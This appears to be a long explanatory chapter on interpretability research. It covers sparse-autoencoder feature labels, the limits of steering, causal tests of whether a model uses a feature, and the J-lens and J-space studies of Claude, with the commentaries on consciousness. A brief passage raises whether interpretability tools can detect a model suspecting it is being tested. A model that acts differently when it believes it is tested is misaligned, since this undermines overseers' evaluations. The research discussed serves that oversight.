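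A language model rates the functional description from 1 to 5 on how well the evidence supports the proposed link. Two researchers independently rated a sample of 40 features and agreed with the model's pass-or-fail decisions in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases.

An AI agent writes the descriptions, looks at the scores, runs further tests and revises what it has written, up to ten times. On 100 features from the model Gemma-2-2B, Liu and colleagues compared it with SAGE, which describes only inputs, and with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method of recording changes in the output words:

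| | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 78.3% (SAGE) | 91.4% |
| Output score | 27.8% (output changes) | 66.7% |

The gains are large, but the comparison favours the new method because its agent could revise the descriptions until they did well on the same scores used to compare the methods. The new method also processed about 758,000 tokens of text per feature, while the earlier output method processed fewer than 5,000.

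The agent found well-supported input and output descriptions for 215 of 250 features. For 70.7% of these, the two descriptions differed in meaning. They usually had a recognisable connection, as with a feature that was active on "tourism" and promoted "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". In about 7% of cases, they had no clear connection. For example, one feature was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

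Lehky and Sejnowski made the same distinction for neurons when they contrasted a unit's receptive field with its projective field. A label based only on the passages that activate a feature describes its receptive field, and for most of these features it would be a poor guide to their effect on the output. Giving both descriptions avoids that mistake, but it doesn't settle whether the feature means "cat", "say something affectionate" or something else, such as "affectionate words are likely here". The functional description also needs some caution, because a language model can usually produce a plausible connection between two topics, and that connection may have nothing to do with how the network links them.

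### When the explainers disagree

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected labels from three language models for all 16,384 features of an autoencoder trained on one layer of Gemma-2-9b, and reports that the models often contradict each other about the same feature. Their labels should be similar if each one simply described what the passages had in common.

They measure agreement by splitting each label into phrases and grouping phrases with similar meanings. If each of the three explainers writes one phrase, the score is 1 when all three match, 1/3 when only two match, and 0 when none match. A low score is a useful warning, but the explainers can also agree on a wrong label. They are models trained on similar text and may all tend to name topics rather than spellings, so all three could write "coffee" for the "coff" feature.

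Kim and colleagues therefore also test whether a label helps a model distinguish passages that activate the feature from random passages, and whether it helps the model pick out the tokens that activate the feature. If a label does well on passages but badly on tokens, the explainer probably recognised the topic but missed a pattern in the words.

A person then looks at some of the features and decides what went wrong. The explainer may have missed a spelling or context that the passages share, which a better label can correct. A better label won't fix the problem if the passages have nothing in common, or if the autoencoder split one concept between two features at an arbitrary point. The explainer seems to have missed the shared spelling for the "coff" feature, while some of the five coffee features in layer 18 might be arbitrary splits.

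### What a cheap label is good for

The best argument for automatic labels is that researchers can use them without assuming they are correct. Ronge and colleagues cite Durmus and colleagues, who worked on this method at Anthropic, as saying that automatic labels are only hypotheses. A typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, but studies that inspect features by hand usually cover about a hundred. With automatic labels, a researcher studying how a model handles coffee can search for that word, get a list of candidate features in seconds and test them.

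Careful testing takes a lot of compute, which supports this defence. Liu and colleagues' agent uses 758,000 tokens per feature, so applying it to 16,384 features would take about 12 billion tokens. It makes sense to label every feature with a method that needs less compute and save careful testing for the features that matter to a particular study.

Testing can also improve the labels. After a few experiments, SAGE replaced the label "negative contractions" with "can't". He et al. trained a model to write labels, rewarding it when text written from a label activated the feature. On the test with new text, the model's labels scored between 27% and 58%, compared with 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default labels.

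But someone has to find the feature before they can correct its label. If a search for "coffee" returns the "coff" feature, a few tests will show that the label is wrong. Someone studying how the model writes about funerals would search for "coffin" or "burial" and miss the feature, because its label mentions only coffee. The study would then omit a feature that affects whether the model writes "coffin" or "casket". To avoid this, the researcher can run sentences about funerals through the model and list every feature that is active on them, whatever its label.

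## Testing whether a model uses a feature

A researcher who lists every feature that is active on sentences about funerals will find the "coff" feature, but the list won't show what the model does with it. The autoencoder won't show this either, because it is trained to reconstruct activations regardless of how later layers use them. The directions it learns may therefore be features of the activations but not features of the model, meaning quantities that the model's own computation depends on.

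### Blue squares

Suppose a layer represents drawings, each of a blue or red square or circle. The layer has a direction for each of "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", all at right angles to one another. A blue square has a strength of 1 in both "blue" and "square". Later layers use the colour for one purpose and the shape for another.

An autoencoder with room for four features could learn these four directions. It could also learn one direction for each combination, such as "blue square" and "red circle". Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but training also penalises the sum of the feature activations, and that sum differs:

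| Dictionary | Features active on a blue square | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Separate properties | "blue" at 1, "square" at 1 | 2 |
| Combinations | "blue square" at √2 | 1.41 |

The autoencoder will therefore tend to learn the combinations, even though no later layer has a special response to blue squares. If one did, the combinations would be the right features, but the activations at this layer would be the same, so no method that uses only these activations can distinguish the two cases.

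Activations can also contain patterns that the model does not use. For example, a model might receive pairs of numbers that always lie on a certain curve but process each number separately. An autoencoder could still learn features for different stretches of the curve.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that it is useful to know that a model represents colour and shape, however it divides them up. Someone who wants the effect of "red" can combine the effects of "red square" and "red circle". But the same argument would justify studying single units, which together contain all the information in a layer without any error. Researchers turned to autoencoders because single units divide that information unhelpfully, so it matters whether the model uses the new division.

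An intervention can test whether the model uses the curve, since changing a pattern that the model doesn't use should have no effect on its output. This test doesn't work for the blue square, because amplifying the "blue square" direction raises "blue" and "square" together. The output will change in ways that fit the label, even though the model has no "blue square" feature.

### Features from an untrained network

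Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders produce features that look interpretable even from untrained transformers with random weights. Random weights still turn each word into its own list of numbers, so the activations for "coffee" are similar each time the word appears, and an autoencoder can assign a direction to them. An explainer model would label that direction "coffee", and the label might score well.

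Nothing in such a network has learned to use the direction. On a theory like Dretske's or Papineau's, the direction would have no content, because training gave no later part of the network a function that depends on coffee. A label that fits the text is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the concept.

A trained model may have a "coffee" feature that it uses, and that feature would also get a good score, so the result doesn't show that the features of trained models are all by-products of the text. It mainly gives researchers a reason to run the same procedure on an untrained copy, as Li and colleagues did with their Othello probes, and to ask what the trained model adds.

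*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related result by Korznikov and colleagues, who instead kept the autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Pushing a feature too far

Steering seems to be a better test than labeling because it changes something inside the model, but it can mislead, as a well-known pair of features shows. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that distinguish known from unknown films, songs, cities and basketball players. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature in the pair was usually more active on unknown names. When they amplified it, the model declined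 to answer almost every question about an unknown name. That result alone doesn't show that the model uses this feature to determine when to decline.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated this work and then tested the conclusion. The feature did track whether a name was known. In randomly chosen pairs of one known and one unknown name, it was higher on the unknown name about 75% of the time. Steering also raised the share of questions that the model declined from 33% to 79%.

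But the steering was very strong. On 400 questions, the feature's value at the end of the name had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. The published method adds 400 times the feature's direction to the activations, and each unit of that raises the feature's value by 0.2825. A typical value therefore becomes

4.8 + 400 × 0.2825 ≈ 118

which is nearly four times the highest natural value. Che and Li then set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the name and left everything else alone:

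| Value of the feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of the natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 49.0% |

The increase of 1.5 points at the natural value could easily be chance. Only the unnatural value had a clear effect. (It was smaller than the effect of the published steering, which also changes the tokens after the name.)

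Pushing a feature far above its natural range can activate a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use. For example, a unit in a later layer might multiply the feature's value by 0.1 and become active only if the result is above 5. The feature's highest natural value, 32, gives 3.2, so the unit stays inactive, but a push to 118 gives 11.8 and activates it.

Training shaped how the later layers respond to values that occurred during training. Their response to a value of 118 shows what someone can make them do, but it is weak evidence of what the state normally does for them, and so of what the feature means. The teapot experiment with the dog classifier has the same weakness unless photographs also produce the value that led to the answer "dog".

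Che and Li tested the companion feature, which is more active on known names, by changing the input instead. The model answered questions about a video game more accurately when they used its common name, "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used its rare name, the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the question with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The activations at that position contained the information that helped, but this feature didn't carry it.

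Natural values can be large enough to change a model's behavior. When Che and Li set a direction for refusing instructions to its average value on prompts that the model refuses, refusals rose by 29 points.

### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li distinguish four claims that people often run together:

- Association: the feature tracks a property, including on new examples.
- Control: changing the feature changes the behaviour.
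- Sufficiency: the feature's natural values are enough to produce the behaviour.
- Use: the model's own way of producing the behaviour depends on the feature.

To test whether a feature is sufficient to produce a behaviour, researchers pair a question about an unknown name with a similar question about a known one, and copy the feature's value from the first into the second. This method comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model describes a network. The score is the share of the natural difference in behaviour that the copied value reproduces. In 148 pairs, Gemma declined 41 more of the questions about unknown names than of those about known names. Copying the unknown-name feature's values gave a score of 0.12, equivalent to about five of the 41 additional refusals.

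For removal, the researchers do the reverse. They copy the value from the known name into the question about the unknown one and measure how much of the difference disappears.

In downstream rescue, researchers first make an edit at an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour. With that edit in place, they restore the feature to its natural value at its own layer and measure how much of the behaviour returns. Suppose the model normally declines 60% of the questions, and the early edit lowers this to 20%. If restoring the feature raises it to 30%, it recovers 10 of the 40 lost percentage points, for a score of 0.25.

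Removal and rescue can give different results because networks often store the same information in several places. If two features carry it and either is enough for the behaviour, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one after an edit that damaged both brings the behaviour back. If the model needs both features, removing one stops the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Che and Li therefore treat either result as evidence of use and take the larger score.

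They applied the tests to the two published features and to some other candidates. In Gemma and in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, they calculated a direction from the average difference between activations for unknown and known names. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, they tested a set of 147 features that Marks and colleagues had linked to subject–verb agreement, as in "the nurse is" and "the nurses are".

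| Candidate | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

For the two single features, no effect was clearly different from zero. The agreement features did very well on nouns that nobody had used to find them. Installing the Llama direction is nearly enough to make the model decline, but the model declines almost as often when the direction is removed. In Gemma, removing the direction makes a large difference but installing it does not. The Llama direction, the Gemma direction and the unknown-name feature could all reasonably be labelled "unknown name" based only on what they track, but they have quite different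 roles.

A model may still use a feature that scores low. Each test on names changed a single token at a single layer, and other parts of the model may have compensated. Changing more of the model can have a much larger effect. Removing the refusal direction at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

The result also depends on the method used to write a value into the model. For the agreement features, Che and Li compared a simple method, which adds the features' directions to the activations, with one that makes the autoencoder's readings match the requested values much more closely. The more exact method did worse, with an installation score of 0.80 and a rescue score of 0.56. Later layers take the model's activations as input, not the autoencoder's readings, so an edit can produce accurate readings and still give those layers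 the wrong activations. Even the simple method can combine a natural feature value with other activations in a way that no real sentence would.

Even when a test shows that a model uses a feature, the feature's meaning can remain uncertain. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine "el" for "the doctor". If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well. The difference matters because the model may be biased if it infers gender from the profession, but not if the sentence has already said that the doctor is a man. Removing the neuron would change "el" whichever label is right, so only mixed cases, such as sentences about women doctors, could show which one is.

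### A disclaimer feature with another effect

People who check a feature's label by steering often try only one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the strength and found that one label described when its feature was active but not what happened when they changed the feature.

The feature, from Gemma-2-2B-it, was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" with human comparison because it activated most on passages in which the model said it was an AI and compared itself with humans. The researchers asked the model open questions, such as what topic fascinated it, and 97% of the unsteered answers contained a disclaimer. When they steered the activations against the feature's direction by about a quarter of their average length, the share fell to 61%, which fits the label. But the share of answers using a collective "we", as in "We could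 say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'", rose from 6% to 100%. The text was otherwise normal, with almost the same variety of words as the unsteered answers.

Amplifying a similar feature in the model Qwen3-1.7B reduced disclaimers from 88% to 34% of answers, and the model produced musings on contemplation instead. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, although the standard check for broken text flagged none of the 96. The Qwen result is therefore partly a breakdown in the model's output, and the Gemma feature is the better example. A screen of 50 Qwen features found no other clean switch of this kind, so we can't tell how common such cases are.

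The label did not correctly describe the effect of pushing against the feature. It is less clear whether the label also fails to describe how the model uses the feature, because the push was the same at every token, including tokens where the feature was not active. An autoencoder feature like this one can be zero but never negative, so pushing against it at those tokens produces a state that the feature could not have produced. The "we" might therefore come from a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use.

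Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that features can stand in for one another, so testing them one at a time can miss their effect. They pushed against three Qwen features that all seemed to concern minds and wonder. With any one of them suppressed, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. With all three suppressed, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 answers across all the prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed equally hard in random directions.

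### Values and pointers

A feature that has a real effect at natural values may still affect different sentences differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes value-like features from pointer-like ones, by analogy with programming variables, which can hold a value or point to where one is stored. A value-like feature, such as one for Paris, is tied to the same information wherever it appears, while a pointer-like feature supports the same operation on whatever the context supplies.

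Copying is the simplest example of such an operation. Hoang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B tasks in which knowledge of the world doesn't help. In one task, the model read a list of random words in which "attorney impair georgia all berry" was followed by "enlarged". When the five words came up again at the end, the model had to produce "enlarged". Another task used invented categories. After examples involving "storpist" and "stopin", the model had to complete "Every storpist is a".

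To find pointer-like features, the researchers looked for features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever the words were. They found between 4 and 78 for each task, depending on the type of autoencoder. In one task, the model had to learn from examples which label went with which pair of words. Removing nine features reduced its accuracy on this task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. The researchers took their value-like features from a test in which swapping features changes the country the model names for a city.

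They then removed each feature in many different contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Each removal gives a list of changes, which one can treat as a direction. If v₁ to vₙ are these directions, scaled to a length of 1, the feature's consistency is the average of

vᵢ · vⱼ

over all pairs of contexts. It is 1 if removing the feature always has the same effect. Suppose that removing a copying feature lowers only the score for "apple" in one prompt and only the score for "car" in another. Those two changes are at right angles, so their product is 0, even though the feature did the same job both times.

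Only 3 of 239 pointer-like features and 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data had one consistent direction. Some pointer-like features are counted more than once because they recur across tasks. About 19% of the value-like features had effects that mostly stayed within a few directions, compared with about 1% of the pointer-like ones. Some of this gap might come from the different ways of choosing the two groups.

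A list of promoted words, a common way to describe a feature's effect, would be useless for the copying feature because the words are different every time. "Copy what came next last time" would be a better name. "Mine" in Othello-GPT is somewhat similar, since the colour of the discs it picks out depends on whose turn it is. But the evidence doesn't yet justify a name as specific as "copy" for any one feature. A feature that is active before nearly every answer in a task might instead mark the format of the prompt, and the researchers removed each task's features together when they measured accuracy, so they didn't measure the effect of any single feature.

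### Features that direct attention

Some features may not be connected to any particular word before or after them. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) try to determine what a feature does from the model's weights, without running any text through the model.

Researchers can compare a feature's directions with the weights that bring tokens into the model and with those that produce the output scores, to see which tokens should activate the feature and which it should promote. One feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and similar words. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens resemble each other in spelling and in the model's own representation, and if its influence is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in the Gemma models met these criteria on average, although the share depends on the thresholds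 chosen.

They also examine how each feature affects the next layer's attention heads. At each position, a head computes a query, which one can think of as a description of what to look for, and a key, which determines how well that position matches the queries of later ones. The match between a query q and a key k is

s = q · k / √d

where d is the number of entries in each. The head then divides its attention in proportion to eˢ. If two earlier positions have matches of 4 and 1, the first gets 95% of the attention. Suppose that the first match is so high only because a feature has changed the query, and that it would otherwise be 1. Removing the feature would then give each position 50%. The feature has helped to decide which word the head draws on, and its direction need not resemble any word at all.

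Liu and Deng used the weights to choose features that should have a strong effect of this kind, then set each one to zero on the text where it was most active. They compared the result with zeroing another feature of similar size that was active at the same position. Zeroing the chosen feature changed the relevant attention more in at least 88% of the pairs in every test, usually by a large factor. Unlike steering, this method removes a value the model produced itself, so it is good evidence that the next layer responds to the feature under natural conditions. However, it measures only the change in attention, which may not affect what the model writes.

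In the Gemma models, features without a recognisable set of tokens tended to influence attention more than semantic features did. The two groups overlapped a lot, and in the early layers of Llama the semantic features could have more influence. A feature can fail the token test and still be meaningful. For example, a feature for the subject of a sentence would fail because subjects have no spelling in common, but it could help an attention head find the word a verb has to agree with.

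### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is the claim that a layer encodes the feature, and the highest is an account of how the network computes its output. A successful probe is enough to support a claim near the bottom, but to support one near the top, researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

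The finding that Gemma's unknown-name feature is usually higher on unknown names belongs near the bottom of this scale. A good label doesn't move it up because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the network need not use a feature that words describe well. Che and Li's measurements are a reason not to place the steering result near the top, even though it involves an intervention and a large change in behaviour. The change appeared only at values that the model never produces by itself.

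Liu and Deng's attention features and Hoang and colleagues' copying features rank higher because removing their natural values changed what the model did next. The agreement features in Pythia rank higher still because their natural values were nearly enough to produce the right verb and to restore it after damage elsewhere. The tests show that the choice between "is" and "are" depends on these features, but they don't explain how the model works out from "the nurses" that the subject is plural, so even these features don't reach the top rank. The account of modular addition does explain the corresponding steps, from the two input numbers to the scores for every answer, in a one-layer network with a single task.

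## Representations that Claude can report

Labels based on activating text depend on which passages someone examined. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, instead started from the model's output and found an internal direction for each word the model can produce. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used these directions to look for states that Claude can put into words. They found that Claude also relies on such states when it works something out without writing down the steps, but not for more routine tasks, such as continuing a text in the same language.

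### From a direction to a word

A language model turns its last layer's activations into a score for each possible next token. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a small change at an earlier layer would affect those scores, at the same position or a later one:

1. At a chosen layer and position, compute how much each number in the final activations would change if each number in the current activations changed slightly. This table of rates is called a Jacobian.
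2. Average the table over many positions in 1,000 samples of text. The result is one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. Multiply J by W, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final activations into token scores.

Each row of WJ is a direction for one token. If v is the direction for "Spanish" and x is the list of activations, the score for "Spanish" is roughly v · x. Sorting the tokens by score gives a list of words that these activations dispose the model to say.

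The averaging matters because a direction may lead to a word in only one context. Suppose that strengthening one direction raises the score for "Spanish" by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in three prompts, an average of 0.2. Strengthening another direction raises it by 0.6 in one prompt and lowers it by 0.3 in the other two, an average of zero. The J-lens ties the word only to the first direction.

A vocabulary has more tokens than a list of activations has numbers, so combining enough of these directions could reproduce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added in positive amounts. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they studied, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. That figure measures size, not importance or the number of facts involved.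 The J-space results concern the layers between the first third, where the J-lens word lists are mostly noise, and the last few, where the lists mainly predict the next token.

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of the brain that Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues ask whether the J-space plays a similar role in Claude.

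### Spanish for one purpose, French for another

In the paper's clearest experiment, the researchers gave the model a short passage whose language was obvious but never named, along with a question or an instruction. They then swapped the strengths of two J-lens directions, such as "Spanish" and "French", at the tokens of the question. If the activations for "Spanish", "French" and everything else were (5, 1, 7), the swap would make them (1, 5, 7). Real J-lens directions are not at right angles, so the researchers have to calculate the two strengths together. After the swap, "French" is only as strong as "Spanish" had been, which avoids the extreme values that made steering misleading in Gemma.

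For a Spanish passage, the results were as follows:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contained a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

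Across eight passages, answers that named the language or used knowledge about it followed the swap on nearly every trial. The swap had almost no effect on the continuations or on whether the model detected the foreign sentence. Yet "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens word lists about equally often in all tasks.

At least two processes in the model use the fact that the passage is in Spanish. The process that answers questions about the language uses the "Spanish" direction. The process that continues the text does not, even though "Spanish" can be decoded with a J-lens while the model is writing the continuation. If Gurnee and colleagues had tested only the continuation, they might have concluded that the model doesn't use this direction, and if they had tested only the questions, they might have thought it was the model's only representation of the language.

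The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, which leaves a gap in the experiment. The activations at the passage's own tokens still indicated Spanish, and the model could have used those, including their J-space part, to continue the passage. But it could also have used them to answer the questions, and its answers followed the swap, so continuing the passage and answering the questions do work differently.

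A similar experiment used the length of a line. Language models can keep track of how many characters a line contains, which helps them predict where it will break. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with lines of similar length and tried to swap any count in the forties for one in the sixties, this time at every position. When the model continued one of these passages, no numbers appeared near the top of the J-lens lists, and the model broke its lines at about the right place with or without the swap. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65 (an exact swap would have given 66). When they asked only for the first letter of the number, numbers appeared at more positions, and the answer changed from F to S. The pattern was similar across eleven passages.

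The swap predictably had no effect during the continuation, since there were no numbers to exchange. More usefully, the experiment showed that the model could use the count to place a line break without representing it in the J-space, and that the count appeared there when a question required it.

Many different computations can also use the same J-space state. When the researchers replaced the J-space direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, the model answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. In 192 such swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer came first 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts whose direction had been weak before the swap, especially numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation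 of them may not match the direction for any one number word.

### Reporting a choice and reasoning with it

J-lens directions would be expected to affect what Claude says, because the method selects them for that effect. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether other representations of the same concepts would work as well. For each concept, they recorded the activations just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, which typically made up 6–7% of its variation, and a remainder. Then they asked the model to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and name it. During this task, they used one of the two parts to replace the model's choice with another.

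The researchers ran a similar test on reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal first. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer. For 90 such questions, the researchers made a separate probe for the unstated step and split it in the same way. The J-space part made up about 10–15% of the probe's variation.

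| What the researchers swapped | Report: new choice among the five likeliest answers | Reasoning: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder had some effect by itself, but the control in the last row shows that nearly all of this effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the J-space values in later layers. This suggests the remainder worked mainly by causing those layers to put the concept back into the J-space.

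Swaps of the unspoken step, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the "spider" direction had changed the answer only because it contained a little of "8", both kinds of swap should have started to work at the same layers.

Neel Nanda, who worked on the Othello and modular addition studies and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, tried to reproduce the results in an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. His report is one of three commentaries that Anthropic invited and published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He got similar results when the unspoken step was translating a word or correcting a typo. In the two-step factual questions,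 though, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step, so the simpler explanation remains possible for Qwen. The tests on planned rhymes and arithmetic did not reproduce the results. Nanda thinks his questions may have been too easy, or Qwen may be less capable. He accepts the main claim that models store intermediate results in a form the J-lens can partly read.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but the model still answered multiple-choice questions and judged sentiment about as well as before. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in the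 J-space.

### A label from the model's own vocabulary

The J-lens labels a direction by its effect on the model's output, so no person or explainer model has to guess a label from the passages that activate the direction. The label therefore describes what Lehky and Sejnowski called the projective field, and the most cautious name for the "spider" direction would be "say 'spider'".

The experiment on legs supports a richer name. The later layers responded to the state by favouring "8", not "spider", which is correct if the animal is a spider. By Papineau's rule, the state therefore represents that the animal is a spider. In another experiment, researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought, then strengthened "lightning" while it read the prompt. The model did not say "lightning" until it reached the point of reporting the thought. A state that meant only "say 'lightning'"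 would have been more likely to produce the word straight away.

However, the words come from people, because the vocabulary is a list of strings from human writing. The J-lens can only name what has an entry in that list. It has no single entry for "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, so the idea appears as "prompt" and "injection", and an observer has to put them together. In another of the invited commentaries, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may have separate entries while "sheepdog" has none. No entry distinguishes a dog that bites from one that is bitten. Similarly, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them.

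A different vocabulary can make other states visible. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens, and Nanda and two colleagues found that tokens meaning "what does this mean" ranked highly at the end of ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of verse without context. When they steered against the directions for these tokens, Qwen missed the pun more often. The result is preliminary, and just removing the directions had little effect. But if Claude has a similar state, the J-lens might not show it under a recognisable name, because English needs several tokens for the phrase.

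A word near the top of the J-lens's list may also be misleading on its own. When Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens gave "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After a few animals, it gave nearly all 80 in the list, including those Claude had not yet read. When the words were unrelated, it gave only about six of those already read at a time. In the animal list, "whale" seems to be part of a representation of animals in general, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Claude was representing a whale.

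Words for feelings are even easier to over-interpret. The researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence without thinking about some named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway, and "damn" appeared on 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the model before its training as an assistant. "Damn" never appeared when they asked the model to think about the concept. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes this as though Claude were recognising its own lapse, but the paper notes that the instruction itself, rather than the failure to follow it, might have caused the word to appear. Researchers could test this by keeping the forbidden concept out of the J-space. If "damn" still appeared, it would not be a response to the failure.

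### Labels in whole sentences

Natural-language autoencoders are not limited to one token per label. They work like the sparse autoencoders in the earlier sections, but use text instead of a list of features. One part of the system turns a list of activations into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. A description could include the facts that the passage is in Spanish and that the user wants the name of an author, which a list of separate words cannot express. To label a feature, a researcher could compare the descriptions of the same activations with and without that feature.

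The reconstruction gives a first check on whether a description is faithful. If x is the original list of activations, x̂ the rebuilt one and x̄ the average over many texts, one can measure accuracy as

1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than the average. A high score shows that the description carries information about the activations. It doesn't show that every statement in the description is true, because the rebuilding part may ignore an invented detail. The two parts could also come to use words as a private code, much as some of the "machine-only synonyms" affected a model in ways that made no sense to people.

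A stricter check would be to change one statement in the description, for example from "Spanish" to "French", rebuild the activations from the edited description, and put them into the model. If the label is faithful, the model's answers about the language should change and unrelated answers should stay the same.

Gurnee and colleagues accept that these methods can express more than the J-lens, but warn that they require far more resources and may produce descriptions with no basis in the activations. Nanda is not fully convinced that natural-language autoencoders can detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. He treats their agreement with the J-lens as some evidence, but he expects some agreement anyway because both methods rely on how the model represents words.

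### Access without a verdict on experience

In Block's terms, the experiments concern access consciousness, not phenomenal consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has many of the functional properties of conscious access in people. They take no position on whether it feels like anything to be Claude. They also do not claim that Claude has the whole architecture described by the brain theory, because they found no clearly separate specialist processes and a transformer has no loops that feed later layers back into earlier ones while it processes a token.

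Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who ran the experiment with hidden numbers, helped to develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In their commentary, they call the J-space a landmark for consciousness research. They hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, so they expect the separate question about experience to disappear once the processing is well understood. They still urge caution about comparing Claude with people, because Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events and no activity that continues by itself. They are not entirely independent reviewers, since they discussed drafts with Anthropic and suggested experiments, some of which the researchers ran.

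Butlin and colleagues, who work on the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, are less convinced that there is a workspace. They agree that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. But they argue that these representations would not form a single workspace if they became accessible in different ways and had little influence on one another, which might be the case. Gurnee and colleagues found that many parts of the network respond unusually strongly to J-lens directions, and took this as a sign of broadcasting. Butlin and colleagues reply that the J-lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so it should find influential ones even if each works through a different mechanism.

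They call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has found in language models, but remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. Experience may require a living body or some other condition that brains meet and Claude does not. *J-Space*, an independent explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, likewise concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

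When the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions, Claude described its own processing in flatter, more mechanical language. Its descriptions of an imagined person waiting for bad news changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general. A system could do that whether or not it has experiences, so the result doesn't show whether Claude has them.

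### Content outside the J-space

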